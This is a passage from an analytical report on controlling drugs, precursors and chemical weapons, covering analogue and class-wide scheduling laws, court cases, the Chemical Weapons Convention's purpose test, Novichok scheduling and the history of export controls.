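For chemicals that the treaty does not list, the INCB keeps a *special surveillance list* of those that drug makers are known to use. The list creates no treaty duties, but it recommends steps for governments and industry and includes "extended definitions" that cover common derivatives of listed precursors. In 2024 and 2025 the INCB added cutting agents and precursors of new psychoactive substances and of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. A second website, PEN Online Light, lets governments send voluntary notices about shipments of unlisted chemicals.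 In 2024 they used it for over 700 shipments, compared with nearly 28,000 on the main system.

Only governments can see the full surveillance list, according to the INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. The EU shares its own voluntary list only with trusted companies. A public list would tell traffickers which chemicals officials are watching and which they are not. But secrecy also means that some companies selling unlisted chemicals can't know when an order should be checked.

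Industry cooperation is uneven. Companies in 16 EU countries made 324 reports of suspicious transactions in 2023, and three countries received about two-thirds of them. Police and customs recorded about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors that year. More than 100 companies in 19 sectors share information through an INCB programme on dangerous substances not covered by the treaties, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). These companies volunteered, so they are probably not the ones most likely to fill a suspicious order.

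EU law also has a catch-all clause that lets member states act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but it has worked poorly. Adopting these powers is optional, and only a few countries have done so. Officials struggle to find enough evidence to intervene when a chemical is unlisted. For trade with countries outside the EU, the clause lets officials stop a consignment but not seize it, so the trafficker may keep the goods and try again.

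In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing its two drug precursor regulations with one. The proposal, *monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025), would create a separate category for designer precursors, with special rules and quicker ways of adding chemicals. Separating them from traditional precursors makes sense because designer precursors have almost no lawful trade for strict controls to disrupt. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in June 2026 (Bąkowski, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, 2026). In March 2026 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted a resolution on better early warning of new drugs and precursors, including pre-precursors and designer precursors.

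### Effects on drug markets

The largest measured effect of any precursor control came from closing suppliers rather than adding a chemical to a list. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had supplied more than half the precursors for American methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared the market before and after, and found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35% and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

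The market soon recovered. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and drug arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Other events can cause the changes seen in a before-and-after study, but so many indicators changed so sharply at once that the closures are by far the most likely explanation. According to the thesis *Precursor to crime*, it is less certain that the results apply elsewhere, because the study used data only from California.

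Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the initial success to the small number of suppliers. They doubted that it would be easy to repeat for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised. Manufacture of the main methamphetamine precursors was also concentrated, with nine factories worldwide according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. The closures resemble control of a key part that only a few licensed companies make, and the recovery suggests that new suppliers replaced the old ones.

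States restricted retail sales of cold medicines at different times. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that had acted with states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the study found no evidence that people used less of the drug, probably because small home laboratories supplied only a little of the market. Closing them still reduces the risk to neighbours and children from fires and toxic waste.

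Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar result for a state law that made the medicines available only on prescription. They compared the state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but found no effect on methamphetamine prices. They thought production might move out of state.

*Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* says that American precursor controls in 1989 and 2006 reduced the availability of cocaine, but only temporarily. It is unclear why these controls worked when similar efforts did not.

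In its latest annual report, the INCB (2026) acknowledges that criminal groups have exploited regulatory gaps, helped by the wide availability of precursors with lawful uses. It also gives an example of a listing that worked. In March 2025, three months after one of the fentanyl precursors came under control, authorities used PEN Online to stop a three-tonne shipment, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. Before the listing, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice. But a single interception cannot show how much got through, especially in shipments that traffickers mislabelled or never declared.

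By rough European estimates, makers would have needed between 181 and 362 tonnes of key precursors in 2022 to supply users of amphetamines in the EU. Authorities seized about 29 tonnes, or between 8% and 16% of that. The share of all precursors seized was probably lower, because makers in the EU also produce these drugs for export.

Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed about 37,400 people in the United States in 2025, 52% fewer than in the 12 months to June 2023. This fall is encouraging but hard to interpret. The DEA believes that China's listings have made some companies reluctant to supply controlled precursors, and that many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them. The listings of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have contributed to the fall, but China's export restrictions of November 2025 came too late to explain much of it.

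## Drug laws that ban a chemical family or an effect

Chemists can redesign a finished drug as well as its precursors. The UN treaties still mostly control drugs by name, and in March 2026 governments added two nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid to their lists, according to WHO (2026). Laboratories could make thousands of chemical relatives of fentanyl alone. Some national laws therefore ban any substance that resembles a listed drug, belongs to a described chemical family or has a drug's effect.

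### The US Analogue Act

The Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug law, sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and holds drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Under the Analogue Act of 1986, courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is an "analogue" of a Schedule I or II drug and is intended for human consumption. The definition has three branches:

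- (i) its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug;
- (ii) its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar or greater;
- (iii) the person dealing in it claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Congress joined the branches with "or", which, read literally, would make caffeine pills an analogue whenever a dealer claimed they were as strong as amphetamine. The government accepts that it must prove (i) and either (ii) or (iii), so in practice the test has two parts, structure and effect.

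Sellers tried to avoid the Act by labelling their products "not for human consumption". Stephen McFadden put such labels on "bath salts", which he compared to cocaine and crystal meth when he sold them to a video store. In 2018 Congress amended the Act so that sellers can't prove a substance wasn't meant for human consumption just by showing that it wasn't marketed that way. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* now lists other evidence that courts may consider, such as an unusually high price.

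In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a dealer must know to be convicted. The trial judge had told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly sold a substance with drug-like effects and meant people to consume it. The Court held that this was not enough, because the government must prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. The government can prove this by showing that he knew the substance was illegal under either drug law, even if he could not name it, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

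Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with the majority's statement that knowing a drug's identity is enough, because a person can know what a drug is without knowing that it is controlled. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. His point applies even more to a new chemical that few people have heard of.

### Similarity without a scale

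*USA v. Galecki* (2023), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, shows how the Act applies to sellers who keep changing their product. Benjamin Galecki and Burton Ritchie ran Zencense, which sold "spice", plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid. When the US government listed one cannabinoid, JWH-018, in March 2011, the industry switched to another, then to XLR-11 when the second was about to be listed. An employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". Federal agents raided the company's Nevada warehouse in July 2012, about ten months before the government listed XLR-11. A jury convicted both men on the theory that XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018.

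The two molecules share a core but differ in two places. The Ninth Circuit held that structures can be substantially similar if they share a significant core and the remaining differences do not materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. A government expert testified that a small change sometimes makes a drug stop working (an "activity cliff"), but that the changes in XLR-11 had not done so. The court therefore rejected the claim that the Act was too vague to apply to XLR-11.

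In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' brief to the Supreme Court, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) argue that nobody can measure substantial similarity. The prosecution's chemist agreed that the term has no scientific definition, that he used his "own criteria", and that colleagues who disagreed with him were reasonable. A former DEA chemist testified that he had told the agency the two structures were not substantially similar. The prosecution then told jurors that the chemistry was for them to decide. A different jury acquitted a retailer of Analogue Act charges over the same company's XLR-11 products.

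Such disagreements arose as early as 1992, in *United States v. Forbes*. One DEA chemist thought a drug called AET resembled two listed drugs because all three belonged to the same structural family. Another focused on a different part of the molecule and concluded that it did not. The court held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET, since a seller could not have worked out in advance whether the Act covered it.

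In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) reply for the government that the law is narrower than the structure test alone, because prosecutors must also prove a similar effect and a guilty state of mind. Galecki and Ritchie kept secret storage units in case of seizures, charged about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri, and knew that customers smoked their product.

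That answer is convincing for sellers who behave as if they expect a raid, but weaker for someone who honestly tries to find out the law. The defence said that a lawyer had advised the two men that XLR-11 was legal, and a chemist had advised them that it was not substantially similar. Neither adviser would testify without immunity, which the government refused. The government also does not publish a list of the substances it considers analogues. The Ninth Circuit's test makes the two parts of the definition overlap, because a difference in structure now matters little unless it changes what the drug does.

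The Act's great advantage is that it can cover a drug before officials list it. But each verdict binds only the parties, so prosecutors may have to prove the same chemistry again to the next jury. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs*, adds that chemists watch which analogues the government lists and quickly alter the structure, so law enforcement lags behind them. Some new drugs also escape the Act because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several drug types. The Act hinders research relatively little because it does not apply to chemicals that are not intended for human consumption.

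### Fentanyl's relatives as a class

The US government first tried to control fentanyl's chemical relatives by listing them individually. Between 2015 and 1 February 2018, the DEA placed 17 of them under temporary control. While reviewing these substances, it collected reports from a limited number of places of at least 492 deaths, according to the DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). On 6 February 2018, it switched to controlling the whole class.

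The DEA's definition describes five types of change to the fentanyl molecule, each at a stated position. A substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes is in Schedule I, unless it is listed separately or has a medical approval or exemption. The class contains several thousand substances because the changes can be combined. In a simplified case with five independent positions and four alternatives to the original at each, there would be 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 new substances.

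Congress extended the temporary order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, and made the control permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. The government may publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the definition. A seller therefore cannot rely on the list, but a chemist can compare the substance's structure with the five changes without having to judge whether it is similar enough to a banned drug. This gives anyone able to identify the chemical much fairer warning than the Analogue Act does.

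The definition is clear, but it ignores the chemicals' effects. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* (2025) notes that scientists do not know what many of these chemicals do. Some may be inactive and others may be useful medicines. Sentencing makes the problem worse, because ten grams of a mixture containing "any analogue" of fentanyl can trigger a five-year minimum sentence, compared with 40 grams for fentanyl itself. Two federal appeals courts have held that an analogue can count for this purpose even if it is already a scheduled drug.

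Researchers need a special registration to work with Schedule I drugs. In July 2025 only 38 were registered to study fentanyl-related substances, a class of thousands of substances, though this figure does not show how many others the rules discouraged. Right on Crime, an advocacy group, warned that simply extending the class control could inhibit valuable research and produce unjust prosecutions. The 2025 law partly addresses the first concern by simplifying the process for research on any Schedule I drug, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025).

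Class control did not end the opioid crisis. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023, more than five years after the DEA's order. This is weak evidence against class control, because fentanyl had been a controlled drug for decades and traffickers could go on selling it. Class control can stop dealers from evading the law with new variants, but it cannot make an already illegal drug harder to produce.

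### China's controls and the next opioids

China's 2019 class control had a clearer effect, almost ending direct shipments to the United States. But it covered only finished drugs, so the trade shifted to precursors.

Makers can also switch to drugs outside the banned family. After China controlled the nitazenes as a class in July 2025, detections of another family, the orphines, increased, according to the UN drugs office (UNODC, 2026). The most common orphine, cychlorphine, is more potent than fentanyl in laboratory tests, and standard drug test strips probably won't detect it. By May 2026 ten countries had reported it, and laboratories had found it in 182 drug seizures and 78 fatal overdoses.

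China's ban may well have accelerated this trend, but it cannot have started it, because cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024. China has since controlled the orphines as a class too, and the British government's drug advisers have recommended a similar rule. Each such rule bans far more substitutes than a single listing would, but officials can write one only after a new family appears.

### Japan's generic scheduling

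Japan has used class control on a larger scale. In 2007 it created a category of "designated substances" for new drugs. It bans their manufacture, import, sale, possession and use except for purposes such as science. By 6 September 2026 the category held 2,484 substances, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *List of "Designated Substances" in Japan* (2026). Generic rules covered 2,125 (about 86%), and officials had named the other 359 individually.

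Those individual entries show how much work remains outside the generic rules. At least eight of them are variants of LSD that differ mainly in the chemical group attached at one position:

| LSD variant | Controlled from |
|---|---|
| 1P-LSD | April 2016 |
| ALD-52 | February 2020 |
| 1cP-LSD | January 2021 |
| 1V-LSD | March 2023 |
| 1T-LSD | May 2024 |
| 1S-LSD | March 2025 |
| 1SB-LSD | March 2026 |
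| 1Fe-LSD | August 2026 |

Five of the eight entries in the table date from 2023 or later. Makers have probably kept producing replacements, since officials would otherwise have had little need for so many entries, though officials may also have become faster at listing. A generic rule for that position would cover the next variant before it appears. Drafters would have to include a broad range of chemical groups, because one recent addition contains silicon and another contains iron, and a list of ordinary substitutes could easily leave out such groups.

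### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect rather than their chemical structure. It applies to any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicinal products and drugs already controlled under older law. Supplying a covered substance can bring up to seven years in prison, but possessing it for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

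The table compares how the American and British definitions treat several products, ignoring other drug laws.

| Product sold for people to take | Analogue Act | US fentanyl class | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic cannabinoid | Depends on the jury's view of its structure | Not covered | Covered |
| Active drug that fits the fentanyl definition | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Inactive chemical that fits the fentanyl definition | Covered only if the seller claims or intends an effect and the structure is similar enough | Covered | Not covered |
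| Opioid from a new family | Covered only if it resembles some listed drug | Not covered | Covered |
| Nitrous oxide | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Without a mental element, a definition this broad would make it a crime for shopkeepers to sell glue. A supplier commits the offence only if he knows or suspects, or ought to know or suspect, that the substance is psychoactive. He must also know that someone is likely to consume it for that effect, or be reckless as to whether that is likely. A shop can therefore sell glue to a carpenter but not to a customer who plainly intends to inhale it. The phrase "ought to" makes the British test easier for prosecutors to meet than the knowledge requirement in *McFadden*.

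Proving the effect of a new chemical is difficult because nobody can ethically give it to volunteers just to get evidence for a trial. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned in 2015 that human experience is the only definitive proof. Prosecutors instead rely on experts, who use published research and laboratory tests of whether a substance acts on the same brain receptors as known drugs. These tests show what a substance does to cells in a dish, so the expert must still infer its effect on a person. The effect of familiar substances is easy to prove, and disputes about them have been over exemptions and wording.

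### Nitrous oxide and poppers

Nitrous oxide is a medical anaesthetic, and caterers use it to whip cream. Two prosecutions for supplying it for inhalation collapsed in August 2017 over the argument that it was an exempt medicinal product. Later that year, in *R v Chapman*, the Court of Appeal held that canisters intended for recreational use were not medicinal products, so whether the gas is exempt can depend on its intended use.

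It was unclear whether the Act covered poppers (alkyl nitrites), which widen blood vessels and give a brief rush. In 2016 the Advisory Council concluded that poppers fall outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, and ministers accepted this. But in *R v Rochester* (2018), a nitrous oxide case, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count too. The ruling undermined the assurance given to shops that sell poppers, although the wording of the Act had not changed. Japan's list names six nitrites and nitrous oxide individually, so the question does not arise there.

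In November 2023 the government made nitrous oxide a controlled drug under the older Misuse of Drugs Act, against the Advisory Council's advice. Possessing it for wrongful inhalation became a crime, while catering and other legitimate uses stayed lawful. Parliament had passed a general ban partly to avoid controlling drugs one by one, but ministers still had to list nitrous oxide by name to punish its users.

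The 2016 Act exempts approved scientific research, and chemists can work on a new compound without a licence if nobody will consume it. It therefore probably burdens laboratories less than a class rule that applies whatever the chemical is for.

### Shops, use and deaths after 2016

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the Act, reviewed it in 2018 and found that open sales had largely ended and more than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Supply had partly moved to street dealers, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

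Use fell in the general population. Among people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales, the share who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in the 2015/16 survey to 1.2% in the 2016/17 survey. The surveys counted nitrous oxide separately, and its use stayed at roughly 9% in that age group. The Act may have worked better on products sold mainly in specialist shops than on a gas that catering suppliers commonly stock. The surveys cover only households, so they miss most homeless people and all prisoners, the groups in which heavy use continued.

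Changes in deaths are harder to attribute to the law. In England and Wales, deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. In Scotland they rose, largely because of illegal benzodiazepine pills sold by street dealers. The government had placed another large group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older drug law in December 2016, so the brief fall in England and Wales cannot be attributed to the effect-based ban alone.

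## The chemical weapons treaty's ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, bans substances by their effect, but it exempts certain purposes rather than certain products. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons but let governments go on making and storing them. The Convention also bans developing, acquiring, keeping and transferring them (Costanzi, 2023, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*).

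A ban on chemical weapons would be easy to evade if "chemical weapon" meant only a filled bomb. A government could keep the chemical in one warehouse and the empty bombs in another, and it would have no banned weapon until it filled the bombs on the day of an attack.

### Each part counts as a weapon

Article II of the treaty contains its definitions. In the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty), chemical weapons are the following things, "together or separately":

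- (a) any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty allows and the "types and quantities are consistent with" that purpose;
- (b) munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or harm by releasing those chemicals;
- (c) equipment "specifically designed" for use directly in connection with such munitions.

The words "together or separately" make each of these a chemical weapon by itself. If an army stores a toxic chemical in one place and its delivery system in another, both are chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. This goes further than the American machine-gun clause, which probably doesn't cover three friends who each keep a third of the parts. Three army units that separately hold the chemical, the shells and the special equipment each have a chemical weapon, however hard the parts would be to put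 together.

Whether the treaty covers munitions and equipment depends on what they were designed for, which an inspector can often determine by examining the object. An ordinary lorry that carries chemical shells is not covered, because nobody designed it specifically for them. Whether the treaty covers a chemical depends on its purpose, because a design test would not work when the same drum of liquid can go to a dye factory or a weapons plant.

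### The general purpose criterion

Under the *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". This definition covers chlorine and many other industrial products, as well as substances nobody has made yet. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes prohibition as the treaty's default.

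The treaty permits four groups of purposes. The broadest is peaceful use, including industry, farming, research and medicine. The others are protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas that would be a chemical weapon if soldiers used it in battle.

Unlike a new designer precursor for a drug, a new nerve agent is therefore banned as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if no official has heard of it.

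Purpose alone would be a weak test, because any government can say that its chemicals are for research. The condition on types and quantities provides a check that does not depend on anyone's word. If a water company uses 50 tonnes of chlorine a year and inspectors find 2,000 tonnes in its store, the company has a 40-year supply, which its stated purpose cannot justify. Similarly, a fertiliser factory's ordinary business cannot justify even a small amount of nerve agent, because it is the wrong type of chemical for that business.

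### Binary weapons

A *binary weapon* keeps two chemicals apart until use, when they react to form the toxic agent. Each chemical may look harmless, so a ban limited to toxic chemicals could miss both.

Article II covers binary chemical weapons through its definition of a precursor, which includes every reactant used to produce a toxic chemical, at any stage and by any method. A reaction inside a shell is one such method. The definition expressly includes the *key component* of a binary system, which is the precursor that does most to determine the toxic properties of the final product and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals.

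The other half is a precursor too. A stock of it intended for binary shells is a chemical weapon, even if it is an ordinary industrial chemical, while an identical stock in a paint factory is not. The treaty also treats equipment for filling the containers of binary munitions as a chemical weapons production facility, so a state cannot avoid the rules on factories by never making the finished agent.

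### What members must declare

Inspectors could not visit every place that holds a harmful chemical, so the treaty has three *schedules*, or lists, which mostly determine what members must routinely declare and what the OPCW inspects. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons or their precursors. Schedule 2 chemicals have more commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are widely used in industry. Routine checks also cover some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, which must report once their output passes a set amount.

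The annex that contains the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". This is easy to overlook. Even a specialist journal ran Kimball's report under the headline *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, which treats Schedule 1 as the list of what the treaty bans. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion.

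The difference became important in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A woman died that summer after coming across a discarded bottle of the agent. Britain accused Russia, which denies involvement.

The treaty's schedules listed no Novichok agents. Costanzi and Koblentz explain in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon.

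Using a Novichok to kill someone was already a violation, and the treaty required any state that held one as a weapon to declare it. But a state that said it was studying Novichoks for defence had no duty to report the work, so the OPCW had no routine way to check the state's claim.

| Item | Chemical weapon? | Duty to declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Novichok held for defence research, 2018 | No | None |
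| The same research after June 2020 | No | Yes, if the agent is on Schedule 1 |
| Novichok held for an attack, at any time since 1997 | Yes | Yes, as a weapon |
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | None |
| Chlorine held for filling bombs | Yes | Yes, as a weapon |
| Empty shell designed to release nerve agent | Yes | Yes, as a weapon |

Closing the gap took 27 months. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal in November. Russia blocked the first proposal in April 2019, then dropped the most disputed part of its own. In November 2019 the members adopted both by consensus, the first change ever made to the treaty's schedules. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, and the first declarations covering them were due that October, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration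 Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

Inspectors may have lost some evidence because of the delay. Members do not have to declare sites they dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed.

The new entries also share some weaknesses of drug lists. Two cover large families of Novichoks, but another names a single chemical, and Costanzi and Koblentz warn that someone could develop unlisted variants of it. A variant made for an attack would still be a banned weapon, so it would be exempt only from the routine declarations.

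### How a court established what a trader knew

The treaty binds states, which must apply its bans to people through their own criminal law. Prosecutors must then prove what a defendant intended or knew. The Dutch case against Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold a mustard gas precursor to Iraq, shows what kind of evidence can prove this. He sold it in the 1980s, before the treaty existed, so prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and war crimes.

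Van Anraat admitted selling the chemical but said he had thought it was for the textile industry. Prosecutors countered that he had routed shipments from Japan through countries including Italy, Switzerland and Singapore, under labels such as "flame retardants" (Taipei Times, 2005). Several witnesses, including a Japanese business associate, testified that he knew the chemicals could be used to kill.

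The European Court of Human Rights set out the appeal court's findings in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Van Anraat had supplied more than 1,100 tonnes in twenty shipments, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely for this precursor. The appeal court used these quantities mainly to show how much he had contributed to the gas attacks of 1987 and 1988. It also found that he knew from at least 1986 that Iraq was making mustard gas from his deliveries, according to the summary in NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*. Since he also knew that Iraq was in a long war and had already used the gas, he must have expected Iraq to use it again.

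The court thought he had acted only for profit, not to help Iraq gas anyone. A rule limited to purpose might therefore not have covered him, just as it does not cover the engine dealer who knows the buyer's plan. He was convicted because Dutch law on complicity required only that he knowingly provide the means.

The genocide charge failed because the evidence did not show that van Anraat knew the Iraqi leaders wanted to destroy the Kurds as a group, or even that he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that they did, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Trade records and testimony could show what he knew about the use of his product, but much less about what he knew of his customer's aims.

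He received a 17-year sentence, which the Dutch Supreme Court cut by six months because the proceedings had taken so long. The court also rejected his argument that the phrase "laws and customs of war" was too vague for a criminal statute. It accepted that some vagueness was inevitable, but thought the law was clear enough for him to have adjusted his behaviour.

### Chlorine and the limits of inspection

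A purpose test is hardest to enforce when a chemical has large civilian uses. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and The Trench says this volume makes any system of routine inspection impossible. Ten tonnes diverted to a weapons programme would be about one part in 5.5 million of annual production.

Syria showed how serious this problem is. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of declared agents and precursors. It kept lawful access to chlorine, which it needed for uses such as treating water, and most of the later chemical attacks in its civil war used chlorine.

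Costanzi nevertheless considers Syria a success for the treaty. He cites a count by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, of 1,444 deaths in 38 attacks before Syria joined and 517 deaths in 311 attacks afterwards. The average fell from 38 deaths per attack to fewer than two. But Ghouta alone accounts for at least 1,200 of the earlier deaths, and perhaps more than 1,400, so the other 37 attacks killed an average of between one and seven people each. The fall in the average therefore mainly reflects the absence of another attack as deadly as Ghouta. The loss of the declared stockpile is a plausible reason for that absence, although fear of foreign retaliation may also have contributed.

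Defenders of the purpose test can argue first that world output matters less than it seems, because inspectors can compare a stock with the needs of the place that holds it. If an airfield has far more chlorine than its water supply requires, its operators need to explain the excess. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council asked Syria to declare, within 90 days, all its chemical weapons, including any chlorine it did not hold for permitted purposes. Syria did not comply, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and in 2021 the members suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

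Records are the second answer, but in Syria they became available only after the government changed. For a decade the OPCW reported that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that its successor had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June 2026. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

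The OPCW had been right about the gaps, but it could not close them while the government was hiding the evidence. As of May 2026, it had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014, and it suspected more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

The treaty's strongest tool is the *challenge inspection*, in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect a site in another member's territory. The site does not have to hold any listed chemical, so a challenge inspection could in principle cover the chlorine that routine inspections leave out. But no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests an inspection loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused member may be able to return a stock of chlorine to ordinary use before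 they arrive.

National governments are therefore largely responsible for the day-to-day supervision of unlisted chemicals. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice for industry and export controls, which some supplier countries coordinate through the informal Australia Group.

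## Export controls on goods that appear on no list

The Australia Group is one of four informal groups of supplier countries that agree on which goods should need an export licence. The other three cover nuclear equipment, missiles, and conventional weapons and related technology. Many of the goods they list are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The groups are not based on a treaty, so each member applies the lists through its own law.

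The EU's list has more than 1,800 items in ten categories, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The American list also has ten categories and gives each item a classification number and a reason for control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. An entry often combines a description with a performance threshold. If an entry covered lathes accurate to within five thousandths of a millimetre, a lathe accurate to six thousandths would need no licence, just as the 60 kW engine stayed under the 100 kW limit.

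Lists are also slow to change. The EU update that took effect in November 2024 carried out decisions the four groups had made in 2023. The groups decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of them. In 2024 the Commission proposed adding items that the groups had not adopted because of such delays. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that governments increasingly create new controls on their own.

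### What Iraq bought in the 1980s

In 1984 a UN investigation found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had obtained some of the precursors and equipment through ordinary trade. Several governments began to require export licenses for particular chemicals, but they chose different ones, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia suggested a meeting to coordinate these controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. These meetings became the Australia Group. A common list was not enough to stop Van Anraat, who used false labels and went on supplying Iraq with a mustard gas precursor after the Brussels meeting.

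The "supergun" case involved much simpler goods. In April 1990 British customs officers seized eight large steel tubes at Teesport. The paperwork described them as pipes for Iraq's petrochemical industry, but they were sections of a gun barrel, over 150 metres long and one metre across inside, which the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull had designed for Iraq. Most of the barrel had already left the country.

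In 1988 the manufacturers had asked the British trade ministry whether they needed licences, and officials had told them they did not. After the seizure, the government said that the tubes were gun parts and had needed licences all along. Both answers fit what officials knew at the time, because a list can require a licence for a gun barrel but not for a pipe, and an official who sees only an order for thick steel tube may not know which it is. Customs began a case against two men involved in the contracts but dropped it later that year.

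Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, sold Iraq computer-controlled lathes that could make car parts or artillery shells. An Iraqi-controlled company had bought the firm in 1987. The firm obtained the export licences it needed by describing the lathes' intended use as general engineering. Customs prosecuted three executives for deceiving licensing officials, but the trial collapsed in November 1992. Government documents showed that officials had known of the likely military use, partly because the managing director had been passing information to British intelligence. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, also conceded in court that he had encouraged machine-tool companies to stress peaceful uses. A judicial inquiry later found that ministers had relaxed the policy on such exports without telling Parliament.

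The two affairs exposed different weaknesses. Officials let the tubes through because they did not know what the tubes were for. A rule based on end use could have helped if anyone had told them the purpose. The lathes already needed licences, so the failure was in how the government used what it knew.

### The American initiative of 1990 and 1991

The United States had controlled unlisted goods for nuclear end uses since the early 1980s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the government extended these controls to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. It announced the extension, called the *Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative*, in December 1990 and published the first regulations in March 1991. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official, says the government had discovered that Iraq was using low-level dual-use items to make weapons.

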